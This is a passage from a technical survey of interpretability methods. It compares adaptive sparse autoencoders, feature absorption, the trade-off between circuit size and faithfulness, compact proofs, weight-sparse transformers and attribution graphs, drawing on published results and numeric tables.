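The closest thing to it is a test of the steepness $s$ on Gemma-2-2B. A low value gives all texts similar budgets, and a high value makes the budgets differ strongly:

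| Steepness $s$ | Smallest $k$ | Largest $k$ | Average $k$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 6 | 96 | 291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58 | 315 | 232 | 0.742 |

Spreading the budgets further apart increased the variance explained by only 0.004, even though the average number of features also rose by 44. In another test by Yao and colleagues, raising $k_{\max}$ to 480 increased the average from 214 to 313 and the variance explained from 0.743 to 0.768. At that rate, 44 more features should add about 0.011, so the wider spread may have done slightly more harm than good. Yao and colleagues take the stable results as a sign of robustness, but the wider spread should have helped if complex texts really needed many more features than simple ones.

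These differences are too small to conclude much from. Another table in the paper gives 0.80 instead of 0.743 for what appear to be the same default settings, a far larger gap than any in this test. Still, the test doesn't support the idea that AdaptiveK works because it matches the budget to the rating.

Short training may also explain AdaptiveK's lead. All the SAEs in the comparison were trained on 250,000 activations, one per text, in batches of 2,048, which is about 122 steps. Stępień and colleagues used about 146,000 steps for Gemma. A method that learns faster would look better after 122 steps, even if the others caught up later. AdaptiveK also has an additional sparsity penalty that TopK lacks.

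Training on last tokens creates another mismatch, because the rating describes a thousand tokens but the SAE reconstructs the activation of only one. If a physics article is cut off at a comma, the probe learns to predict a high rating from that comma's activation. Yao and colleagues tested other positions on Gemma-2-9B and found that reconstruction was similar throughout, but $k$ was already 267 at the tenth token and rose only to 290 at the thousandth. Because $k$ varies so little, it looks more like a rating of the whole text than a count of what each token represents.

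AdaptiveK also requires researchers to choose a budget. Yao and colleagues say a single training run replaces the usual search over values of $k$, but researchers still have to set $k_{\min}$ and $k_{\max}$, and raising $k_{\max}$ from 320 to 640 nearly doubles the average number of features.

### Learning the number from the error

SoftSAE, the method that Stępień and colleagues propose, also predicts $k$ for each input, but without any ratings. A small network reads the activation $x$ and computes

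$$\hat{k} = k_{\max} \cdot \sigma(\text{MLP}(x)),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network learns $\hat{k}$ from the reconstruction error. If an input would benefit from more features, training should raise its $\hat{k}$.

Training can't learn $\hat{k}$ with ordinary TopK, because changing $\hat{k}$ from 32.1 to 32.2 leaves the same 32 features active. The error stays the same, so it gives no indication of whether $\hat{k}$ should go up or down. SoftSAE replaces the all-or-nothing selection with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $\hat{k}$, with weights close to 1 for high-scoring features and close to 0 for low-scoring ones. A small increase in $\hat{k}$ then slightly raises some of the weights, which changes the error.

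Without a limit, $\hat{k}$ would simply grow. SoftSAE therefore adds a penalty that depends on the *average* of $\hat{k}$ over the batch and a target $k$:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta(\text{average of } \hat{k} \,-\, k)}\right).$$

The penalty is close to zero when the average number of features is well below the target, and it grows by about one for each extra feature above the target. Inputs therefore still share a pool of features, but a network, rather than a threshold, determines how many each input gets.

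Stępień and colleagues argue that a threshold varies the number of features for the wrong reason. Several features may score highly because they duplicate one another, not because the input contains several concepts. The objection is fair, since two identical features can both pass a common threshold. A separate network could, in principle, learn to keep only one.

Stępień and colleagues also cap the number of features per input. In all their experiments, they set $k_{\max}$ to twice the target, so with a target of 80 no input can have more than 160 features. AdaptiveK's cap is proportionally tighter, since its maximum of 306 is only 1.4 times its average of about 215 on Gemma-2-2B. Mutual Choice and BatchTopK have no such limit. If a few inputs are much more complex than the rest, which is when an adaptive budget should help most, the two capped predictors will give those inputs too few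 features.

Stępień and colleagues connect $\hat{k}$ to local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent ways in which data can vary near a given point. They look at the images with the highest and lowest $\hat{k}$, but don't compare $\hat{k}$ with an estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality. The images with the lowest values show single objects, many of them birds, on plain backgrounds, and those with the highest values show crowded scenes or contain writing.

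I find this more persuasive than the corresponding result for AdaptiveK, because nobody gave the network a definition of complexity.

$\hat{k}$ matches complexity less closely on edited images. Blurring part of a complex image, or filling that part in to match the background, lowered $\hat{k}$ more than covering it with a black rectangle did. The rectangle's sharp edges apparently count as content, so $\hat{k}$ tracks what CLIP represents, which isn't always what a person would call complex.

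### Information hidden in tiny weights

The soft weights approach zero but never reach it, which causes a problem that ordinary TopK doesn't have. Stępień and colleagues found that an SAE can learn to hide information in features with extremely small weights.

A feature with a weight of 0.001 uses only a thousandth of a slot, so it adds almost nothing to the penalty. But if the decoder makes that feature's direction a thousand times longer than usual, the feature contributes as much to the reconstruction as one with a weight of 1. Even at the usual length, thousands of tiny contributions can add up. During training, the SAE then appears to reconstruct the activation from 80 features while using many more. After training, SoftSAE rounds $\hat{k}$ and applies ordinary TopK, which removes the hidden contributions and makes the reconstruction worse.

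To fix this, they end training with a phase in which they freeze the network that predicts $\hat{k}$, replace the soft weights with ordinary TopK, and continue training the rest of the SAE. On Gemma, this phase takes up the last 10,000 of about 146,000 steps. Features that TopK doesn't select contribute nothing during this phase, so the SAE has to reconstruct its input without them.

This fixes the features, but perhaps not the number of features allotted to each input. The network learned those numbers while the SAE could still hide information. If the SAE hid more information on complex inputs than on simple ones, $\hat{k}$ would be too low for the complex inputs, and the final phase couldn't correct it because the network is frozen.

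A better soft selection step might reduce the problem. *LaPrune* (2026) proposes one and compares it with LapSum, which SoftSAE uses, on activations from an image model. With a dictionary of 4,096 features and $k$ fixed at 32, its method had a lower error than both LapSum and ordinary TopK in all eight runs. However, ordinary TopK was a very weak baseline, with an error 1.155 times the variance of the activations, which is worse than always guessing the average activation.

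### Reconstruction and feature absorption

SoftSAE doesn't reconstruct activations better than simpler methods. On Gemma with a target of 80 features, it used 74.4 and explained 0.874 of the variance, while BatchTopK used 75.6 and explained 0.882. TopK also explained 0.882, but it used slightly more features than the other two. At a target of 320, SoftSAE and BatchTopK both used 302 features, and SoftSAE explained 0.920 of the variance compared with 0.928 for BatchTopK. On CLIP, SoftSAE roughly equals TopK at low targets and falls slightly behind at higher ones.

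This is unsurprising because, for a given set of features at right angles, a common threshold already minimizes the total squared error, so a network that predicts $k$ can at best match it. The network could do better only where features overlap, and any such benefit seems to be outweighed by imperfect predictions, the cap and the change of selection rule. Training on Gemma also took about six hours instead of two and a half.

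Stępień and colleagues think the main advantage is better features, particularly less absorption. Absorption happens when one concept implies another. For example, the word "snake" starts with S, so an SAE could represent it with two features, "starts with S" and "snake". But it can use just one if the "snake" feature also encodes the first letter. The other feature then comes to mean "starts with S, except for snake". Someone who relied on the label "starts with S" would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "snake".

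Yao and colleagues describe the standard test, which uses first letters because the right answers are known:

1. Train a linear probe on the model's activations to find a direction for each letter.
2. Identify the SAE features that mainly represent that letter.
3. Find words on which these main features supply less of the letter's direction than the activation contains.
4. Measure how much of the missing part other features supply.

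If the main features contribute $P_{\text{main}}$ along the letter's direction and the absorbing features contribute $P_{\text{abs}}$, the absorption fraction is

$$\frac{P_{\text{abs}}}{P_{\text{abs}} + P_{\text{main}}}.$$

For example, if "starts with S" contributes 2 and "snake" contributes 6, the fraction is 6/8, or 0.75. The table gives the averages that Stępień and colleagues found on Gemma:

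| | Active features (target 80) | Variance explained (target 80) | Absorption (target 20) | Absorption (target 80) | Absorption (target 320) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 80.0 | 0.882 | 0.255 | 0.159 | 0.048 |
| BatchTopK | 75.6 | 0.882 | 0.317 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| SoftSAE | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.299 | 0.093 | 0.029 |
| Matryoshka | 75.0 | 0.869 | 0.105 | 0.015 | 0.110 |

At a target of 80, SoftSAE has less absorption than TopK, even with fewer active features, but at a target of 20 it has more. The number of active features matters more than whether it varies by input, since TopK's absorption falls by four fifths when the target rises from 20 to 320. That fits the explanation above, because saving a slot helps an SAE less when it has many.

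Matryoshka SAEs have by far the least absorption at targets of 20 and 80. They normally select features with BatchTopK, so the number of features they use also varies by input. But at a target of 80, BatchTopK alone has an absorption of 0.116, compared with 0.015 for Matryoshka SAEs, so the reduction must come mostly from how Matryoshka SAEs train their dictionaries.

SoftSAE does best at a target of 320, where it has the lowest absorption of the four methods. It also scores highest there on a test of whether removing one class's features leaves the classification of other classes intact, with 0.250 against 0.178 for Matryoshka and 0.174 for TopK. At a target of 80, it scores lowest on the same test. The tables don't report variation between training runs, so it's hard to tell how many of these differences would reappear in new runs.

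Yao and colleagues also report less absorption for AdaptiveK than for published SAEs on the same layer of Gemma. Those SAEs were trained on 2,000 times as much data. Yao and colleagues count this difference in AdaptiveK's favour, but it could equally explain the lower absorption. An SAE must learn a feature for snakes before that feature can absorb the letter S, and an SAE with very little training may not have learned many features that specific.

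### Matching the length of the activation

A method that needs neither ratings nor a second network comes from Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*. If features are at right angles and have length 1, the squared length of an activation equals the sum of the squared strengths of its features:

$$\|x\|^2 = \sum_i a_i^2.$$

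Lee and colleagues assume that this holds approximately for real features, and they call the resulting estimate Approximate Feature Activation (AFA). Their SAE selects features from the highest score downwards until the squared scores add up to about $\|x\|^2$. The activation determines the number of features, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a $k$.

The AFA rule handles duplicates well. In the earlier example, an activation of length 3 had two identical features that each scored 3, and a common threshold kept both. The AFA rule stops after one, because that feature's squared score, $3^2$, already equals the activation's squared length.

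Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the approximation. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two features in a dictionary of size $D$, then

$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{1 + \varepsilon(D-1)} \;\le\; \sum_i a_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|x\|^2}{1 - \varepsilon(D-1)}.$$

The upper limit is valid only if $\varepsilon(D-1)$ is less than 1, which is never true for a dictionary with more features than the activation has dimensions. In such a dictionary, some weighted combination of features adds up to zero. We could add any multiple of those weights to the feature strengths without changing the activation, so the sum of squares has no upper limit. SAEs use this kind of dictionary, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether the rule selects too many features.

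The approximation may still work in practice, since only a few features are active at once and their overlaps partly cancel. Lee and colleagues report reconstruction errors comparable to those of TopK and BatchTopK. The method has no $k$ to set, which is convenient but also a drawback for someone who wants an explanation of a certain length.

### Getting more out of a fixed budget

Some of the problems that motivate adaptive budgets have other solutions. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) keep $k$ fixed and add a penalty on the scores before TopK selects from them. They tested two penalties separately on activations from three image models.

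One penalty lowers the scores of all features that TopK leaves out for an image but selects for another image in the same batch. With this penalty, the images that activate a given feature resembled one another more. For CLIP with $k = 64$, their average similarity rose from 0.464 to 0.505, while the variance explained stayed at 0.824.

The other penalty concentrates the scores on fewer features. It uses the ratio of the sum of the scores to the square root of the sum of their squares. The square of this ratio is a rough count of how many features really matter:

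$$\text{effective number} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

Four scores of 3 give $144/36 = 4$. Scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1 have the same sum but give only $144/84 \approx 1.7$. With this penalty, an SAE still selects $k$ features for every image, but the first few carry more of the information.

The concentrating penalty makes it easier to change the budget later. An ordinary TopK SAE adapts to the $k$ it trained with, so its error rises if someone later uses either fewer or more features. With the penalty, the error rose less when Jacquier and colleagues kept fewer features and stayed nearly flat when they kept more. A simple classifier also needed fewer features to recognize what an image showed, although its accuracy with many features was about the same. A researcher could therefore train one SAE and shorten its explanations afterwards. Jacquier and colleagues haven't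 tested this on language models, and they apply the same cutoff to every image, so the budget isn't yet adaptive.

TopK SAEs can also activate different numbers of features for different inputs, even though $k$ is fixed. Many of them set negative scores to zero after selecting the $k$ highest, and Huang and colleagues note that when $k$ is large, the $k$-th highest score is often negative. In that case, $k$ is only an upper limit on the number of active features. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a TopK SAE with $k = 640$ had only 461 active features.

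The features closest to the cutoff are the least reliable. In Huang and colleagues' paraphrase test on GPT-2, 94% of the active features nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. They then added a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the share of rare features that survived paraphrasing by almost 9 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction error. BatchTopK and JumpReLU also have cutoffs, so their borderline features may be just as unstable, but Huang and colleagues tested only TopK.

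## How much larger must an explanation be to become more faithful?

Researchers compare SAEs by counting the features needed to rebuild an activation. For circuits, they can measure how the faithfulness score $F$ rises as they add edges. On one well-studied task in GPT-2 small, about 3% of the edges are enough for an $F$ of 0.87, but reaching 0.95 takes between a quarter and half of them.

### Ranking the edges

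To draw such a curve, someone has to decide which edges to add first. The direct way is to give one edge its value from the corrupted prompt, run the model, and see how much the output changes. For GPT-2 small, this takes 32,491 runs for every pair of prompts, one for each edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all these effects at once with a method called edge attribution patching (EAP):

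1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one, and record what each edge carries. Call the two values $e$ and $e'$.
2. On the clean prompt, compute how fast the output score $m$ changes when the edge's value changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives this gradient for every edge.
3. Multiply the two:

$$\text{score} = (e' - e)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial e}$$

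4. Sort the edges by the absolute size of their scores, keep the top $k$, and measure $F$. Raise $k$ until $F$ reaches the target.

The score is exact only if the output changes in a straight line between $e$ and $e'$, which it often doesn't. When Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the true effects in a small model, they found that the scores accounted for only 27% of the variance.

Suppose an edge carries 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output rises with the edge's value up to 1 and then stays flat. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers the output by 1, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the gradient at 2 is zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is 0.4 and the score's magnitude is 0.8, much closer to the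 true effect of 1. Hanna and colleagues use five points, though three would have been enough on the tasks they tested. Even EAP-IG's scores don't match the true effects closely, but its circuits are still faithful, so the ranking of edges apparently only has to be roughly right.

Both versions also score each edge as if it were the only one to change. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) instead learn jointly which parts of GPT-2 to keep. They compared their circuit with one from plain EAP, each with 96.7% of the edges removed. On a task where the full model favours the right name by 3.18, their circuit favoured it by 3.20, while the EAP circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. The number of edges at which an EAP curve reaches a target is therefore only an upper bound, possibly a loose one, on the size of the smallest circuit that reaches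 it.

Their circuit keeps only 21 of 144 attention heads, compared with 116 for EAP, which sounds very compact. But it also keeps about 24,600 of the 36,864 neurons inside the MLPs. (The paper's summary table lists 12,300 as active, but the layer-by-layer counts show that this is the number removed.)

### The last few points cost the most

The most detailed curves are in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), which used EAP-IG on two versions of GPT-2 small. The task was to name the indirect object. For example, the model should continue "Anna and Mark had lunch, and Mark gave the book to" with "Anna". The corrupted prompt swaps the two names.

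Both versions started from the published model and trained on the same billion tokens. The standard version trained normally. The other received adversarial training, in which half the weight went to inputs with small disturbances chosen to make the model's predictions as bad as possible. Afterwards, both versions preferred the right name on more than 99% of the prompts. These are the smallest circuits that reached each level of faithfulness, among the sizes Elimadi tested:

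| | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarially trained | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

For the standard model, raising faithfulness from 70% to 95% makes the circuit about 31 times as large. The circuit at 95% contains half of the model's edges, so it is hardly a summary. The adversarially trained model reaches 95% with 6% of its edges.

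The underlying values of $F$ show where the cost arises:

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model's curve is almost flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. A target of 85% gives a circuit of 1,000 edges and a target of 90% gives one of 4,000, although the two circuits differ by only 0.03 in $F$. Where the curve is this flat, a small and fairly arbitrary change in the target greatly changes the reported size.

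Very small circuits do badly too. With 64 edges or fewer, $F$ is negative for both models, so the circuit is worse than the fully corrupted run. Elimadi suggests this happens because the ranking uses absolute scores, which lets in edges that push against the right answer. The 20 "most important" edges on their own therefore make the model favour the wrong name more strongly than the corrupted run does, so they can't be used as a rough explanation.

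Benchmarks often condense the curve into one number. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes two such numbers that MIB uses, the area under the curve and the area between the curve and 1. Elimadi calculated the area under the curve with edge counts on a logarithmic scale and got 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. By this measure the standard model does better, even though it needs eight times as many edges at 95%. The logarithmic scale gives the step from one edge to two as much weight as the step from 8,000 to 16,000, so the area depends heavily on circuits that are too small to work.

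### Reading a coarse grid

Elimadi tested only 16 sizes, each roughly double the last. If the curves rise steadily, a reported size of 16,000 means the actual size needed is between 8,000 and 16,000, and a reported 2,000 means it is between 1,000 and 2,000. The standard model's circuit at 95% could therefore be between 4 and 16 times as large as the other model's. At 85%, both sizes are between 512 and 1,000, so either circuit could be almost twice as large as the other.

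The curves don't rise steadily, though. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but drops to 0.92 with 4,000. If we also require every larger circuit on the grid to stay above 95%, the model needs 8,000 edges, and its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold. Its advantage at 90% remains under this stricter rule.

Elimadi measured each model once, on 200 prompts, and did not estimate how much the counts would vary with other prompts. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. All four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks needed 1,000 to 2,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%. In a second pair, trained on different text, one model needed 4,000 edges at 90% and 8,000 at 95%, while the other needed 1,000 and 2,000.

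### Fewer features, but not always fewer edges

Elimadi also trained SAEs on one layer of each model. Using a method similar to EAP, Elimadi multiplied the change in each feature by the gradient, then counted how many of the top features made up a given share of the total.

| | Features active on the task | 50% of attribution | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,612 | 48 | 193 | 343 |
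| Adversarially trained | 1,196 | 43 | 163 | 276 |

Here too, the number of features rises faster than the percentage, since reaching 90% in the standard model takes about seven times as many features as reaching 50%. But these percentages are shares of estimated influence, so 343 features don't necessarily give an $F$ of 0.9.

The adversarially trained model uses fewer features at every level, but its circuit is smaller at 90% and 95%, not at 80% or 85%, and is larger at 70%. The result at 70% is weak evidence by itself, because the difference is one step on the grid and the second pair of models showed the opposite. The tie at 85% is more convincing evidence that fewer features need not mean a smaller circuit. Across models trained with different attack strengths, the number of active features fell from about 1,600 to 1,180, while all but one of the circuits stayed at 1,000 edges.

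One reason the feature and edge counts can diverge is that the features come from a single layer, whereas the edges run through the entire model. Suppose one feature stands for "Mark has already appeared twice". A single attention head could write it, or ten heads could each write a tenth of it. The feature count is one in both cases, but the second circuit needs many more edges. Elimadi's experiment shows that the counts diverge, but it doesn't show that this is the reason.

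### Enough to work, enough to break

A high $F$ shows that a set of edges is *sufficient* for a behaviour. A different test checks whether the edges are *necessary*, meaning the behaviour fails without them. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran both tests on the same circuits and got very different sizes.

Their prompts were pairs such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should be followed by a noun for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should be followed by a noun for a thing or an event. They scored each model by how much higher it rated nouns for people than nouns for things, and used only pairs on which the model got both prompts right. Then they looked for the smallest circuit with an $F$ of at least 0.85, again with EAP-IG. For the second test, they changed only the 20 highest-ranked edges in the model.

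| | Edges in the sufficient circuit | $F$ without the top 20 edges | Lowest $F$ without 20 other high-ranked edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Removing 20 edges destroys the behaviour in all four models, but restoring it takes between 1,342 and 16,806 edges. None of the other sets of 20 tested, which were drawn from edges ranked 21st to 200th, did comparable damage when removed. A search of the remaining edges found no backup circuit.

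The two results are compatible if the top edges are a bottleneck. The connection from the input to the first MLP ranks very high, and differences between the two kinds of verb are visible from the start. But the first MLP has little direct effect on the choice of noun, which comes mostly from later MLPs. If the later MLPs depend on the first one's output, cutting the early connection disables them all. Keeping only that connection isn't enough, because nothing is left to turn its information into an answer. An engineer could therefore use an explanation limited to 20 edges to decide where to intervene, but it wouldn't explain how the model arrives at the noun.

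Punzo and colleagues count all connections between the same two components as one edge. If each connection is counted separately, GPT-2's circuit has 3,188 edges, about three times as many as Elimadi's models needed for the indirect-object task at the same faithfulness. The ratio is rough because the grids and the training differ, but it suggests that a fixed number of edges would suit one task much better than the other. Punzo and colleagues attribute the larger circuits to how many things their task combines, such as word meanings and the plausibility of events.

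Percentages can also mislead when models differ in size. Qwen's circuit has more than twice as many edges as Gemma's, but Punzo and colleagues describe it as much smaller than the others. It contains only 1.74% of Qwen's edges, while the other circuits contain 7 to 13% of their models' edges.

The problem gets worse in larger models. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, looked for circuits behind gendered words in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, with prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't". They accepted an $F$ of 0.8 and added edges 10,000 at a time. They call the resulting circuits quite small, because 10,000 edges are under 1% of the model and even 100,000 are under 7%. That is fair as a measure of how localized the behaviour is, but 10,000 edges are too many for a person to make sense of. Because of the step size, a circuit that needed only 2,000 edges would also be reported as having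 10,000.

### Proofs that get shorter and weaker

An average $F$ does not guarantee anything about inputs outside the test set. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn explanations into proofs of a lower bound on a model's accuracy over *all* inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

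In these models, the attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, so most of the attention goes to the largest, and the head then copies whatever it attends to. A proof can use as much of this explanation as its author likes. The proof must assume the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out, instead of the value from a contrasting prompt.

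| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The length of a proof is the amount of computation needed to check it, so here a more detailed explanation gives a *shorter* proof. The proof in the first row uses no explanation. The second takes about four million times less computation to check and loses less than five percentage points. The third takes only 16 times less computation than the second but loses another 25 points.

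All these proofs are about the same models, whose true accuracy is 99.9%. The guarantee weakens because each simplification is only approximately true. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for models that fitted the simple description of attention more closely. This supports using the guarantee as a measure of faithfulness.

The main obstacle is that small errors compound in the proof. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. If a proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst way, the bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee becomes useless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't compound in practice. If so, a short explanation of a deep model may be accurate but take a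 lot of computation to prove accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the proof method for testing the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found in other ways, and cites two later papers on it, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. But the original experiments cover only a toy task and models without MLPs.

### Training models to have smaller circuits

A researcher could also change the model to get a better curve. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

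They then looked for the smallest circuit that performed each of 20 simple tasks to a fixed standard. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well. For example, one task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single weight:

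1. An early MLP sets one neuron to a positive value on any quotation mark, and another to a positive value on double marks and a negative value on single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit detects nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model did make this error, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a high score on the task used to find the circuit.

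Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Among models of the same size, those with more zero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have a meaning of their own, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

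But the small circuits may not always be faithful. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main comparison on English text. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was mixed. Drori then invented a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

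In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the search for circuits used only prompts in which the names had opposite genders. A circuit can pass this test by using the second name and choosing the other gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits failed almost completely, so they can't be what the model was using.

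Part of the problem was the pressure to make circuits small. Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros instead of their averages, which Gao and colleagues use, because zeros gave smaller circuits. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the choice between "he" and "she". In the discussion of the post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition pointed out that a search can remove important nodes whose effects cancel. The researcher proposed removing random or deliberately harmful subsets of the unused nodes instead, much as Bushnaq and colleagues do with pieces of weights.

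## Can one explanation serve a whole task, or does each prompt need its own?

The circuits in the previous section each had to work for a whole task, so they may include edges that matter for only some of its prompts. An explanation of a single prompt can omit the edges that don't matter for that prompt, but it may be wrong about other prompts. Which approach gives the shorter explanation depends on the number of prompts to explain.

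### Shared costs and costs per prompt

A set of explanations for $N$ prompts has a shared part, which the sender transmits once, and a further part for each prompt:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{shared}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\text{prompt } i \mid \text{shared})$$

Naming one of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges takes about 15 bits. Suppose a circuit of 1,000 edges covers all 1,000 prompts of a task, but each prompt needs only 200 of those edges. Suppose also that the prompts fall into five families and 300 edges are enough for each family.

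| | Shared bits | Bits per prompt | Total bits | Parts listed for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit for the task | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 | 1,000 edges |
| One circuit per prompt | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000,000 | 200 edges |
| One named part per prompt | 3,000,000 | 10 | 3,010,000 | 1 part |
| One circuit per family | 22,500 | 3 | 25,500 | 300 edges |

The method in the third row stores the circuits from the second row in a catalogue and names each one. Every explanation then has a single part, but the catalogue grows by 3,000 bits with each new prompt, just as the lookup table of activations grew with the dataset.

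Separate circuits have the smallest total only if there are fewer than five prompts. But someone who wants to understand one prompt would rather read 200 edges than 1,000. Families use 70% more bits than the single circuit, but make each prompt's explanation 70% shorter.

### From a prompt to a graph

The best-known explanations of single prompts are attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built them for a small 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The procedure has five steps:

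1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, it has a large dictionary of features, but it predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs instead of rebuilding its own input. A feature that reads the activation at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLPs. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, add the difference between the real and the predicted MLP outputs, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
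4. Draw a node for each active feature at each token, each input token, each added difference (an "error node") and each likely output. Draw an edge wherever one node directly affects another.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.

An edge from $s$ to $t$ has the weight

$$e_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the target. Because attention is fixed, the weights of the edges into a feature add up to that feature's total input. The price of this simplicity is that the graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it.

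For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word, and these lead to features that promote "DAG".

Without the third step, the research model's largest transcoder produced the original model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out very easy predictions. The exact match on the chosen prompt therefore comes partly from that step, and doesn't show that the features explain the prompt well.

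### Influence, completeness and replacement

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these rescaled weights, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other node along paths of any length. By default, they keep the most influential nodes until these account for 80% of the influence on the output, then keep edges until these account for 98% of what remains.

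With an adaptive budget, the researcher sets the share of influence to keep, and the number of nodes depends on how concentrated the influence is in each prompt.

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and input tokens rather than from error nodes. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node.

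The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the output back to the input tokens without meeting an error node:

$$0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.60$$

The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.78$$

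Completeness gives partial credit for a path that later reaches an error node, and replacement doesn't. On one real prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Their replacement score is probably lower because their paths are longer and have more chances to reach an error node.

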